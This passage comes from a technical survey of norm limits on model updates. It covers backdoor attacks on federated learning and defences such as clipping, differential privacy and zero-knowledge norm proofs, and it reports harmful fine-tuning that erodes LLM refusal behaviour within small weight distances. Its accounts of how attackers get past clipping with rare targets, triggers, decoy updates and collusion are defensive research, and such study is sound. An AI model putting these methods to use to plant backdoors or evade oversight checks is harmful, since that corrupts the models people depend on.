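before aggregating, which is the rescaling operation described earlier with a limit of M. With M = 1, the update of length 500 shrinks to length 1 and moves the average by only 0.01. The server could instead reject every update longer than M, but an attacker who knows M would then send one that just meets the limit.

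The arithmetic depends on equal weights. Many servers give more weight to participants who report more examples, and Wen and colleagues warn that an attacker can exploit this. If 99 honest participants report 100 examples each and the attacker claims a million, the attacker's clipped update gets 99 per cent of the weight and moves the model by 0.99.

Even with equal weights, an attacker who adds 0.01 in each of 500 rounds can move the model by a total of 5, enough to reach the backdoored model if nothing counteracts the movement. Honest participants' training usually does. If it removes 5 per cent of the attacker's accumulated change every round, the change levels off at 0.2, where the amount removed each round equals the 0.01 added. If it removes only 0.1 per cent per round, the change reaches 3.9 after 500 rounds. The protection from a given clipping limit therefore depends heavily on how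 strongly honest data counteracts the backdoor.

### Backdoors on common inputs

Sun and colleagues trained a small network to read handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 participants in each round. One participant in every round was an attacker trying to make the network read 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. The attacker knew the limit M on update length and stayed within it by projecting the local model onto a small ball around the shared one, then scaling the resulting update up to length M.

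In most rounds, about 90 per cent of honest updates had a norm below 2. A norm limit of 5 did not stop the attack, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) reports that the limit of 3 cut the attack's success rate from 89 to 5 per cent. The attack was also weaker when the attacker took part only once in ten rounds.

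The assumption that an attacker takes part in every round is a strong one for a large phone network. To make up 3.3 per cent of the average round, an attacker would need to control 3.3 per cent of all phones, or 330,000 out of ten million. If the server picks 1,000 of those ten million phones at random each round, it picks any particular phone only about once in 10,000 rounds.

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, tested both attackers who take part once and attackers who return in every round. They used two image tasks and three attacks designed for a server that clips updates: the projection attack just described; Neurotoxin, which changes weights that honest participants rarely update; and Wen and colleagues' attack, which anticipates later rounds.

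Without a limit, one update from one participant was enough to plant a backdoor. With an L2 limit of 4 for the digits or 5 for the photographs, all three one-off attacks failed. The table shows the results when one attacker took part in every round.

| | Handwritten digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Participants per round | 30 of 3,383 | 40 of 100 |
| Common target | Ordinary 7s read as 1s | Green cars read as birds |
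| Success without a limit | Over 95% | Over 80% |
| L2 limit that stopped the attack | 1 | 5 |
| Limit too loose to stop it | 10 | 30 |
| Limit so tight that it slowed learning | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rare target | 7s with a bar, in the European style, read as 1s | Southwest Airlines planes read as trucks |
| Rounds until half of the rare targets were misread, despite a suitable limit | 75 | 500 |

The limit also lost its effect on common targets as the number of attackers grew. For the digits, the attackers' success rate stayed near zero while they made up at most 6.6 per cent of each round, but exceeded 50 per cent when they made up 26.7 per cent. For the photographs, the success rate was low when attackers made up at most 5 per cent of participants and exceeded 50 per cent when they made up half. This is expected because clipping limits each participant separately, and a group of attackers can divide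 a large update among its members.

Clipping works better against attackers who only want to ruin the model, because they have to work against nearly everything the honest participants teach it. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, such attacks reduced accuracy by less than 6 per cent when the clipping limit was suitable.

### Why rare inputs get through

Honest participants have many ordinary 7s, so their training quickly corrects a model that reads them as 1s. Few of them have 7s with a bar through them, so their training does little to correct the same error on those. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests without a limit, a backdoor inserted once on ordinary 7s almost disappeared within a few rounds, while one on barred 7s lasted at least 200 rounds. Under a suitable limit, attacks repeated every round succeeded on less than 10 per cent of the common targets throughout training, but slowly became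 more successful on the rare ones.

Attacks on rare targets also worked when the attacker trained honestly on mislabelled examples, without manipulating the update. The update the server receives then looks like one from someone with unusual handwriting. Lycklama and colleagues conclude that a norm bound can't block such attacks without also preventing the model from learning unusual examples.

An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding a trigger. When Lycklama and colleagues added a pixel pattern to the common targets, the attack's success rate under the limit rose by more than 85 percentage points for the digits and 25 for the photographs.

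Some triggers are harder to implant under a norm limit. Naseri and colleagues used a single white pixel in the corner of a digit image, and a limit of 3 kept the attack's success rate to 7 per cent over 300 rounds. The trigger's small size may be one reason. In a linear model, changing the score by 1 through a single pixel of brightness 1 takes an update of length 1, while a pattern of 25 such pixels needs an update of length only 0.2. An attacker who can choose the trigger could therefore use a larger one.

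### The dispute over anticipating attacks

Earlier attacks optimized the backdoor for the current round without accounting for whether later training would erase it. Wen and colleagues' attacker simulates several future rounds, using the attacker's own data in place of the other contributors' data. The attacker then adjusts the malicious update so that the backdoor still works after those simulated rounds.

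They tested it with a limit on update length and about ten participants per round, drawn from a total of 100 to 2,000. The attacker took part in 50 or 100 of the first 500 rounds, chosen at random. The table gives the average success rate from the last attack onwards, over five runs.

| Task and backdoor | Earlier attack (%) | Anticipating attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a trigger pattern, similar data for all participants | 59.4 | 80.6 |
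| The same, with different data for each participant | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| Next-word prediction after a chosen phrase | 11.0 | 31.3 |
| Sentiment of tweets that name a particular film director | 26.9 | 29.9 |

Wen and colleagues concluded that the attack works against a tight limit even when the attacker has few opportunities. Lycklama and colleagues ran the same attack in every round and found that a suitable limit stopped it. Three differences between the experiments help explain why their results differ.

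The most important difference between the two papers is probably the target of the attacks. Wen and colleagues used trigger patterns and rare phrases, while the attacks that Lycklama and colleagues stopped targeted ordinary images of 7s and green cars. Lycklama and colleagues also found that attacks on rare and triggered inputs succeed despite a limit, so the two papers' findings agree more than their headline claims do.

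The weight of a single participant also differed. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, each of the ten participants had a weight of 10 per cent. In the photograph task of Lycklama and colleagues, 40 participants together replaced 40 per cent of the model in each round, so each had a weight of 1 per cent. Wen and colleagues found that the attack needed more rounds when more than 20 participants took part in each. Weight can't be the whole explanation, because the attack in the digit task failed even though the attacker could move the model further in total. With a weight of one thirtieth, that attacker could move it by about 17 times the limit over 500 rounds, compared with 10 times the limit for 100 attacks at a weight of one tenth.

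Finally, the limits may not have been equally tight. Lycklama and colleagues based theirs on the length of current updates, but Wen and colleagues don't report the value of theirs. Testing both kinds of target with the same limit and number of participants would show how much each difference matters. Because an operator can't choose the attacker's target, the results for rare inputs and triggers are safer to rely on.

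Wen and colleagues also tried other ways of combining updates. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter instead of the average. If five participants propose changes of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 100, the average is 20.1 but the median is 0.1. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Krum keeps several. A trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values and averages the rest, did not defend well against the anticipating attack. The other three methods did, but they noticeably reduced ordinary accuracy. They also need each participant's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

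### Backdoored updates shorter than honest ones

More recent attacks can work with short updates. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines 3DFed, an attack that trains the backdoored model to stay close to the current shared model. The attack's updates can be shorter than honest ones, so a limit high enough to admit honest updates leaves the malicious ones unchanged.

Their main comparison doesn't include plain clipping, but clipping would not alter 3DFed's updates, so the results without a defence indicate how it would perform. Without a defence, 3DFed succeeded on 77 per cent of test images for handwritten digits, 97 per cent for CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and 100 per cent for CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). Attackers made up 4 of the 20 participants in every round, or 20 per cent, and clipping already looked weak at that share in the earlier experiments. The same share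 of a network of ten million phones would be two million, so these results don't show that a lone attacker could do the same.

The success of Krum-type methods in 2022 was specific to the attack. The 3DFed attack sends conspicuous decoy updates that make the backdoored ones look normal by comparison. Against it, Multi-Krum rejected a quarter of the honest participants and none of the attackers, and the backdoor succeeded on 85 to 100 per cent of images.

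Wan and colleagues' own defence measures sensitivity instead of length. It computes a Lipschitz constant for each neuron, collects the highest 5 per cent in each layer and uses them to sort the participants' models into two groups. If the groups differ enough, it discards the one with the higher values. This reduced 3DFed's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97 to 10 per cent. The rate for a model with no backdoor would probably be about the same, since one image in ten already belongs to the attacker's chosen class.

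An attacker who knew about the defence could defeat it by penalizing high sensitivity during training. The backdoored models then had lower sensitivity than the honest ones, so the server discarded the honest models and the backdoor succeeded every time. Keeping the larger group of models solved this problem, but relies on most participants being honest. Like the median, the method requires the server to examine individual models.

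### Choosing the limit

A good limit is only slightly longer than a typical honest update, and honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges. If they shrink from 2 to 0.5 during training while the limit M stays at 3, an attacker's update can be 1.5 times as long as an honest one at the start and six times as long by the end.

Lycklama and colleagues therefore have participants report the length of their updates in each round and set M to 1.5 times the median reported length. In their experiments, this gave limits between 0.24 and 0.86 for the digits and between 1.96 and 2.81 for the photographs. These limits stopped the attacks on common inputs without slowing training. Using the median as the limit would affect half of the participants, and a multiplier of 15 let the attacks through. The multiplier still needs tuning, but it depends less on the network than a fixed length does.

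The server uses the median of the reported lengths to limit the effect of dishonest reports. If 95 participants report lengths of about 1 and five attackers report 1,000, the average rises to about 51, while the median moves from the middle of the honest reports to about their 53rd percentile. As long as most participants are honest, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, so the server doesn't have to verify the reports.

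The median report can still shift considerably. If 40 of 100 participants exaggerate, the median rises to roughly the 84th percentile of the honest reports. If the same 40 report zero, it falls to about the 17th percentile, and the tighter limit slows everyone's training. A server with some public data can compute its own update and base the limit on that update's length instead of on the reports.

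### Checking the length of a hidden update

Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel in the total. If one participant sends 5 + r and another sends 7 − r, the server can compute the sum, 12, but not what each participant contributed. Because the server can't see individual updates, it can't clip them. Clipping by the participants themselves doesn't stop an attacker, who won't do it.

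Lycklama and colleagues' protocol requires each participant to prove that their update is within the limit. For each entry in the update, the participant sends a commitment, a coded value that hides the number and prevents the participant from changing it later. The server can add commitments together without opening them. The participant also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that every hidden entry is in the permitted range and reveals nothing else about it. The server discards the update if the proof fails.

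This is enough for an L-infinity limit. For an L2 limit, the participant also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than M². The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so a participant could cheat by using a large entry whose square counts as a small number. If the arithmetic wrapped around at 101, an entry of 45 would have a square of 2,025, which is 20 × 101 + 5 and so would count as 5. The participant must therefore prove separately that each entry is small.

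These proofs require a lot of computation and bandwidth. For a model with 262,000 parameters, an L-infinity proof took 154 seconds on a fast machine, and the participant had to upload 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection. At that rate, an update to a billion parameters would require uploading nearly 200 gigabytes. A low-rank adapter with a million parameters would require about 200 megabytes, which is more realistic.

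Spot checks reduce the computation. After the participant commits to the whole update, the server asks for proofs about randomly chosen entries. If at least 0.5 per cent of the entries exceed the limit, checking about 3,700 random entries misses the violation less than once in 100 million times, whatever the size of the model. This cut the time from 154 seconds to 9 but did not reduce the upload. The guarantee is weaker, because an attacker who enlarges a single entry will probably escape detection. Lycklama and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in practice, since their one-off attack on the photographs failed completely when at most 2 per cent of the entries were over the limit.

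Spot checks are unsuitable for an L2 limit because a participant could exploit the wrap-around with a single unchecked entry. To reduce the work needed for L2 proofs, participants can train in a random subspace chosen so that an update has the same length there as in the full model. In one test, this cut each update from 273,000 numbers to 40,000, but accuracy fell from 86 to 82 per cent.

### What noise adds

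Clipping limits an attacker's direct contribution, but not the difference between the final model and the one that training would have produced without the attacker. Honest participants' later updates depend on the altered model and may move it further in the same direction. The server can get a guarantee about the outcome of the whole training run if it also adds random noise to the clipped average.

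The best-known guarantee of this kind is differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two groups of participants that differ by one person, and let A be any set of possible final models. A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such groups and sets,

P[T(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε · P[T(D′) ∈ A] + δ.

The definition is meant to prevent anyone from inferring from the model whether a particular person took part, but it also limits sabotage. Suppose the probability that training produces a model with a certain backdoor is 0.1 per cent without the attacker. With ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, adding one attacker can raise that probability to at most about 2 per cent. The guarantee covers any backdoor and any trigger, including ones nobody has thought to test for.

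The protection weakens quickly as more attackers work together. For two attackers, the factor e^ε becomes e^2ε, and the probability can rise to about 40 per cent. For three, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it no longer limits the probability.

Both clipping and noise are necessary. Without clipping, one participant could send an update so large that the noise would not mask its effect. If there were no noise or other randomness in training, it could always produce model X with the attacker and a slightly different model Y without the attacker. The probability of X would then be 1 with the attacker and 0 without, which violates the inequality for every ε when δ is below 1, however close X is to Y.

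Sun and colleagues found that a little noise helped against their attack when the norm limit was 5. But the privacy loss adds up over the rounds. By the simplest accounting, 300 rounds at ε = 0.5 each give a total ε of 150. The privacy guarantee depends on e^ε, and e^150 has 66 digits, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Naseri and colleagues compared this weak noise with enough noise for a total ε between 1.2 and 3. The table shows the success rate of a backdoor with one attacker in every round.

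| Task | Clipping limit | No defence (%) | Clipping (%) | Clipping and weak noise (%) | Differential privacy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with one white pixel | 5 | 88 | 37 | 16 | 6 |
| Red cars read as cats | 10 | 90 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| A chosen word after a sentence about London | 10 | 83 | 62 | 57 | 40 |
| Tweets containing "I feel great" read as negative | 15 | 95 | 43 | 35 | 15 |

Differential privacy gave the lowest attack success rates but reduced ordinary accuracy more than clipping did. Accuracy on the digits was 78 per cent, compared with about 90 with clipping, and accuracy on the tweets was 55 per cent, compared with about 80. The comparison also understates how well clipping can work, because it used a limit of 5. With a limit of 3, clipping alone held the attack's success rate on the digits to 7 per cent, nearly as low as with differential privacy, while ordinary accuracy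 stayed at about 90 per cent.

The low success rates were observed in the experiment and do not follow from the theorem. The usual calculation of ε assumes that the server selects participants at random, but the experiment placed an attacker in every round. The server should also be the one to add the noise. When Naseri and colleagues had participants add noise during their own training and the attackers left it out, the backdoor worked better than with no defence.

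CRFL, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses clipping and noise to certify individual predictions. In each round, the server clips the parameters of the whole shared model, rather than the separate updates, and adds Gaussian noise. When the model is in use, many noisy copies of it vote on each answer. For a given input, the certificate guarantees that a backdoor in the attackers' training data did not change the winning answer. This guarantee holds only if the trigger the attackers add to their examples is small enough, and the limit depends on the number of attackers, the share of their examples that carry the trigger and the number of training rounds.

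A small shift in the parameters causes only a small shift in the vote, as in Chen and colleagues' guarantee for noisy copies, so the certificate holds as long as the winning answer is sure to stay ahead. A single clipped model without noise has no such vote. If the right answer's score is only 0.001 above another answer's, an attacker who moves the model by 0.01 in one round may be able to reverse the decision.

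## Testing the bound and stating what it guarantees

Most limits on updates come without a proof. A server might set its clipping limit from the median length of recent updates, and a developer might set a radius from past fine-tuning runs. A developer can test such a limit by looking for a model inside the allowed set that fails the specification. Finding one shows that the limit doesn't guarantee the specification, even if ordinary updates produce models that meet it.

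### Searching for the worst model in the set

The search works like training with projection, except that its goal is to make the model worse. Starting at the anchor, the program finds the small parameter change that raises a harm score fastest, makes that change and projects the result back into the allowed set. It repeats these steps many times. It also runs the search from several starting points, because a single search can get stuck before it reaches the worst model. The search has to use a smooth score in place of the actual harm test, so the developer then runs the actual test on the worst models found.

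In the refusal example, the weights were (1, 0.1) and the model refused a request with features (0.1, 1) because its score was 0.2. With a limit of 0.25 on the L2 norm of the update, the search moves the weights directly against the request's features and lowers the score to −0.05. The model then complies, so the developer has to reject the limit. With a limit of 0.19, the search finds no failure, and a calculation confirms that none exists, which is usually not possible for a language model.

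One model that fails within the bound disproves the guarantee, but not finding one proves little, because the search may have been too short. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, trained a model on harmful examples while keeping it close to the original. After 60 steps, a moderation model classed 8 per cent of its answers as harmful, and its L2 distance from the original was 0.90. After 600 steps, 73 per cent were classed as harmful and the distance was 0.88. A tester who stopped at step 60 might have accepted a distance limit of 1.

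That limit would also have interfered with honest users' training, because benign tasks moved the model by more than 2. Limiting the change in the model's internal values worked no better. Between steps 120 and 480 of a similar search, that change stayed at about 35 while the share of harmful answers rose from 12 to 59 per cent. Lu and colleagues also tested Lisa, a defence that restricts the distance from the original weights, on training data where 10 per cent of the examples were harmful. Averaged over four tasks, it reduced harmful answers only from 70.7 to 52.5 per cent.

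A developer can check the search by running it on a set known to contain a failing model, such as a ball large enough to include a version deliberately trained to be harmful. If the search finds no failure there, then finding none in a smaller ball is very little evidence that none exists.

The search also has to cover every update an attacker could produce. If anyone can submit an update, that means the whole allowed set. If every update comes from a frozen hypernetwork and outsiders control only the documents it reads, the developer can search over documents instead. This narrower search may justify a larger limit, but the developer has to repeat it whenever the hypernetwork changes. In both cases, the tested model should include all active adapters and any rounding in the deployed file.

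### Why random changes are a weak test

Adding random noise to the weights and checking whether the model still passes is much easier, but this test can miss failures when there are many weights. In the refusal example, which has two weights, about 21 per cent of random updates of length 0.25 make the model comply, so a few dozen trials would almost certainly find the problem. With 100 weights and the same safe radius, the share falls below one in 10²⁰.

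The reason is that a random update spreads its length over all the available directions. Suppose a score is linear in p parameters, so that an update u changes it by u·x. The worst update of length r points directly against x and lowers the score by r‖x‖. For a random update, the squared components along p perpendicular directions add up to r², and on average each has an equal share, r²/p. The typical component along x is therefore r/√p, and the score typically moves by only

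r‖x‖ / √p.

For a billion parameters, √p is about 32,000, so a random update typically has to be about 32,000 times as long as the worst-case update to have the same effect. Testing more random directions barely helps, because the largest effect among 100 of them is usually less than three times the typical effect of one.

Real networks aren't linear, and long random changes do damage them through the curvature of the loss, but that damage can be far less than the worst change of the same length would cause. Suppose the loss of a billion-parameter model has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and 0 in the others. A change of length r along one of those 100 directions raises the loss by r²/2. A random change of the same length raises it by about a ten-millionth as much, so a random change must be about 3,200 times as long to do equal damage.

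In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a version of this result for small changes and measured the difference on trained networks. They changed each parameter by up to a fixed amount, either at random or in the direction given by the gradient of the loss.

| Task and measure | Original score | Largest change per parameter | After a random change | After a gradient-based change |
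|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, accuracy (%) | 72.5 | 0.001 | about 72.5 | 22.2 |
| | | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy (%) | 94.3 | 0.001 | about 94.3 | 36.1 |
| | | 0.01 | 75.1 | 10.0 |
| German–English translation, BLEU score | 35.3 | 0.001 | about 35.3 | 33.6 |
| | | 0.01 | 34.8 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 0.001, a random test would have found nothing wrong with any of these networks. Changing only 100 parameters of the ImageNet network, by up to 1 each, cut its accuracy to 0.1 per cent when the changes were chosen using the gradient, while random changes of the same kind had almost no effect. The gradient-based change is only an estimate of the worst one, so the worst case may be more severe.

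### What the safety basin measures

The safety-basin experiments in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* applied random changes of this kind to four open language models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each layer, the program drew a random direction and scaled it to a fraction of that layer's norm. It then gave the changed model 80 harmful requests and searched the answers for typical refusal phrases. All four models showed the sudden loss of safety described earlier.

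Suppose a model with seven billion parameters remains safe under random changes of up to a tenth of its norm. If its refusal score were linear in the parameters, a deliberately chosen change about 1/84,000 as long could have the same effect. The width of the basin therefore indicates how well a model tolerates random noise, but not how far an attacker or an ordinary training run can safely move the weights.

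In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, training on only ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to 90 per cent for Llama-2-7B-chat, and from 5 to 95 per cent for Vicuna-7B. The paper explains this as training that moves the model out of the basin, and says that a model remains safe while it stays inside. That is true if "basin" means the connected region of safe models, but tests along random directions don't show where that region ends in the direction of training. The researchers used the line between the original and final models to plot the training path, because a random direction is almost at right angles to the path.

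They also proposed a score, VISAGE, which averages the safety margin over random directions. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna and was slightly safer after fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the score predicts resistance to harmful training, because it comes from only two models and both failed.

Later papers have nevertheless used the score to measure robustness. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages it over 100 random directions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies it to a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B and interprets the result as robustness to "parameter noise and adaptation". The test supports only the claim about noise, because training doesn't move the weights at random.

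A better test uses directions that are likely to be harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) moved the weights of three models, including Qwen3-8B, along two "danger" directions it constructed to represent unsafe changes. All three models' safety scores fell steadily as the weights moved further. This test is still weaker than a search because it checks only a few straight lines, and a worse model may lie elsewhere at the same distance.

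Researchers disagree about how common harmful directions are. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the gradients that matter for safety lie in a low-rank subspace, which would explain why random changes rarely affect safety. But Lu and colleagues restored harmful behaviour in every trial even after restricting the update to a randomly chosen subspace, and concluded that harmful directions are everywhere.

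These findings are compatible because training within a random subspace still searches for an effective update. In a linear model with p parameters, the most effective update in a random m-dimensional subspace typically has √(m/p) times the effect of the most effective update overall of the same norm. For eight billion parameters and a million-dimensional subspace, that is about 1/89. A single random direction would typically have about 1/89,000 of the effect. A few directions can therefore account for most of a model's sensitivity, and a search that avoids most of them can still succeed with a somewhat longer update.

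### Backdoors inside tight limits

A search for backdoors also has to keep the model's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) searched for backdoored models inside a box around a trained network, where no weight could move by more than a fixed limit. They tested three text classification tasks (the sentiment of film reviews, subjective or objective sentences, and positive or negative opinions) and the classification of CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes.

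| Task and network | Original accuracy (%) | Limit per weight | Backdoor success (%) | Accuracy on clean inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 80.0 | 0.001 | 52.1 | 79.6 |
| | | 0.005 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| | | 0.01 | 92.5 | 75.8 |
| | | 0.1 | 100 | 78.9 |
| Photographs, 20 layers | 91.5 | 0.002 | 18.1 | 86.8 |
| | | 0.005 | 90.6 | 87.3 |
| | | 0.01 | 99.8 | 89.8 |
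| Photographs, 56 layers | 93.3 | 0.002 | 75.4 | 89.3 |
| | | 0.005 | 99.9 | 92.0 |
| | | 0.01 | 100.0 | 92.2 |

Without a backdoor, about 50 per cent of the text inputs and 10 per cent of the photographs would get the attacker's chosen answer. The tightest limit therefore stopped the attack on film reviews almost completely. With a limit of 0.01, the backdoors succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of inputs across all three text tasks and two types of network.

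Tight limits made the backdoors easier to notice. The film-review model lost seven percentage points of accuracy on clean inputs with a limit of 0.005, which an ordinary test would reveal, but only one point with a limit of 0.1. Combining a tight limit with a strict accuracy test therefore protects a developer more than either does alone, although the test would help less with the 56-layer network, which lost little more than one point at 0.005.

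The same limit protected deeper networks less. With a limit of 0.002 per weight, the backdoor succeeded on 18 per cent of photographs in the 20-layer network, 37 per cent in the 32-layer network and 75 per cent in the 56-layer network. This is expected, because a limit per weight allows a larger total update in a network with more weights, though greater depth may also have made the networks more sensitive. The limits that worked here are not a guide to safe values for a language model, because these networks are small by current standards and Garg and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the original training data.

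Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, worked out when a small change is enough. Near a well-trained model, a backdoor exists within a distance of approximately

ΔL / (‖g‖ · cos(g, H⁻¹g)),

where ΔL is the improvement needed on inputs with the trigger, g is the gradient of the loss on those inputs, and H is the curvature of the loss on clean inputs. The distance is short when the trigger is strong, which makes g large, and when it uses features that hardly vary in ordinary data. Changing the weights on such features has little effect on clean inputs. A blank corner of an image and a rare word are typical examples.

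Suppose one feature of a linear model is zero on every ordinary input. If a trigger sets that feature to 5, increasing its weight by 0.2 raises the score by 1 without changing any ordinary score. If the trigger sets it to 50, increasing the weight by 0.02 has the same effect. Limiting the weights therefore can't exclude every backdoor of this kind unless the inputs are also limited. A claim about backdoors has to specify which triggers it covers, and a search for them has to vary the trigger as well as the weights.

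In an experiment on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a clean network on 640 images, some of them with the trigger, moved its weights by an L2 distance of 1.51 and produced a backdoor that worked 97.6 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty on distance reduced the movement to 0.88, and the backdoor still worked 93.5 per cent of the time. Clean accuracy was 93.7 per cent, compared with 94.7 before the attack. A backdoored network trained from a random start was 44.1 away from the clean one, so distance depends more on how the attacker trained the model than on whether it has a backdoor.

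The nearby backdoors were also harder to detect. A test of how confidently a network classifies random noise exposed the distant model but missed the nearby ones. Further training on clean images completely removed the distant model's backdoor but only partly removed the nearby model's. So in these experiments, a norm limit would have excluded the backdoor that was easiest to find by other means.

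### From test cases to use

Even a perfect search or certificate covers only the cases in the test. To say something about future use, the developer has to treat those cases as a random sample of future ones and allow for bad luck in the draw. For an error score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the allowance. If the true average error must be at most δ, the average on N test cases must be at most

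δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N),

where β is the accepted probability that an unlucky sample makes the conclusion wrong. With 1,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence (β = 0.05), the margin is 0.039. A model that must be wrong at most 10 per cent of the time therefore has to be wrong on at most 6.1 per cent of the test cases.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use this correction and also give one based on Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only a limit on how much the scores vary. The table compares the two at 95 per cent confidence. Its last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with every test case passing.

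| Test cases | Hoeffding margin | Chebyshev margin, greatest possible variance | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.087 | 0.158 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.071 | 0.0030 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.00030 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.00003 |

The last column is the useful one for rare, serious failures. If a model fails once in 10,000 cases, the probability that it passes n independent cases in a row is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000 cases. A developer who wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, or about 47,000 if the plan allows for one failure. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million cases for the same conclusion, because its bound does not tighten when the failure rate is close to zero.

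In a certified region, this calculation can cover every model at once. Interval bound propagation gives a worst-case error for each test case over the whole region, and the developer applies the margin to the average of those errors. The conclusion then holds for any update within the region, even one chosen after seeing the test. A search can't guarantee this, because even if it finds the worst model for the 1,000 test cases, another model in the set might do much worse on new ones.

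The test cases must also be separate from the ones used to fit the region. If a program widens a box until the error on 1,000 examples just reaches the threshold, the box is fitted to those examples, and its error on others is likely to be higher. The same problem arises when a developer computes several boxes and keeps the best. If ten boxes share a test set, dividing β by ten corrects for the choice and raises the margin from 0.039 to 0.051. After a series of tasks, the shortage of stored data matters more. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' procedure draws 200 examples per task when it recomputes a box, and testing on that many would require a margin of 0.087.

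Developers can easily overestimate how many of their test cases are independent. If a developer produces 30,000 harmful prompts by rewording 300, and the model responds the same way to every rewording of a prompt, the test contains only about 300 independent cases. If the model passes them all, the developer can conclude that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is below 1 in 10,000.

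The inference also fails if the model's use changes. Suppose a model always gives a harmful answer to one type of request, which makes up 1 in 20,000 test prompts. Its overall failure rate is 0.005 per cent. If that type grows to 5 per cent of all requests, the failure rate also rises to 5 per cent. A developer who can show that no type of request will become more than ten times as common can multiply the tested limit by ten. But an attacker who knows which request produces the harmful answer can send only that request, and an average over typical requests doesn't limit the failure rate in that case.

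### What a written claim should contain

For someone else to be able to check the claim "Updates are limited to a norm of 1", the developer has to add what the limit applies to, what it is meant to prevent and when it stops holding. The example below uses an invented classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developer has certified a box for the final layer and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

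| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Anchor | The final layer of version 3.2, identified by a cryptographic hash of the file |
| Allowed set | A listed lower and upper limit for each weight and bias in that layer, measured after adding all updates together; no other parameter may change |
| Specification | The model misses at most 10 per cent of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm for at most 20 per cent of patients without pneumonia |
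| Test data and result | X-rays of 2,000 patients with pneumonia and 2,000 without, drawn at random from three named hospitals and not used for training or for fitting the box. The worst-case error rates on these images are 6.5 and 16.0 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence in both limits together, the rates in use are at most 9.6 and 19.1 per cent |
| Threat assumed | Any update to the final layer, including one from malicious training data; the claim excludes altered images, hidden triggers and tampering with the projection program |
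| Deployed format | 32-bit weights, which a program checks against the box after loading the file that the hospitals run |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier if a hospital changes its scanners or the mix of patients changes substantially |

A model that reports pneumonia in everyone would never miss a case, so the test also limits false alarms. Checking two error rates requires a margin of 3.0 percentage points instead of 2.7 to keep the chance of being wrong about either at 5 per cent.

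Without a certificate, a developer can claim only that they found no failing model, not that every model in the set passes. They should report the number and length of the searches, the starting points and the worst result. They should also report whether the same search found a failing model in a set known to contain one, so that readers can judge how hard the developer tried to find a failure.

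### Pre-agreed changes to medical devices

In the United States, medical-device manufacturers can already seek authorization for future updates by submitting a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan should describe the planned modifications, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The guidance may have been revised since then.

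A certificate could serve as evidence in a plan, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest, but the guidance doesn't require a bound on parameters. It calls for the manufacturer to test each modified version against criteria fixed beforehand. For a device that receives a few updates a year, those tests are practical and can cover properties that the certificate leaves out, such as performance on a new scanner.

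A plan also requires the modified device to stay within its intended use, so a plan for improving pneumonia detection would not let the manufacturer market the classifier for tuberculosis, even if the new weights were inside the certified box. An update for pneumonia that falls outside the box isn't necessarily unsafe, but the certificate doesn't cover it. If the plan allows it, the manufacturer can test that version separately.
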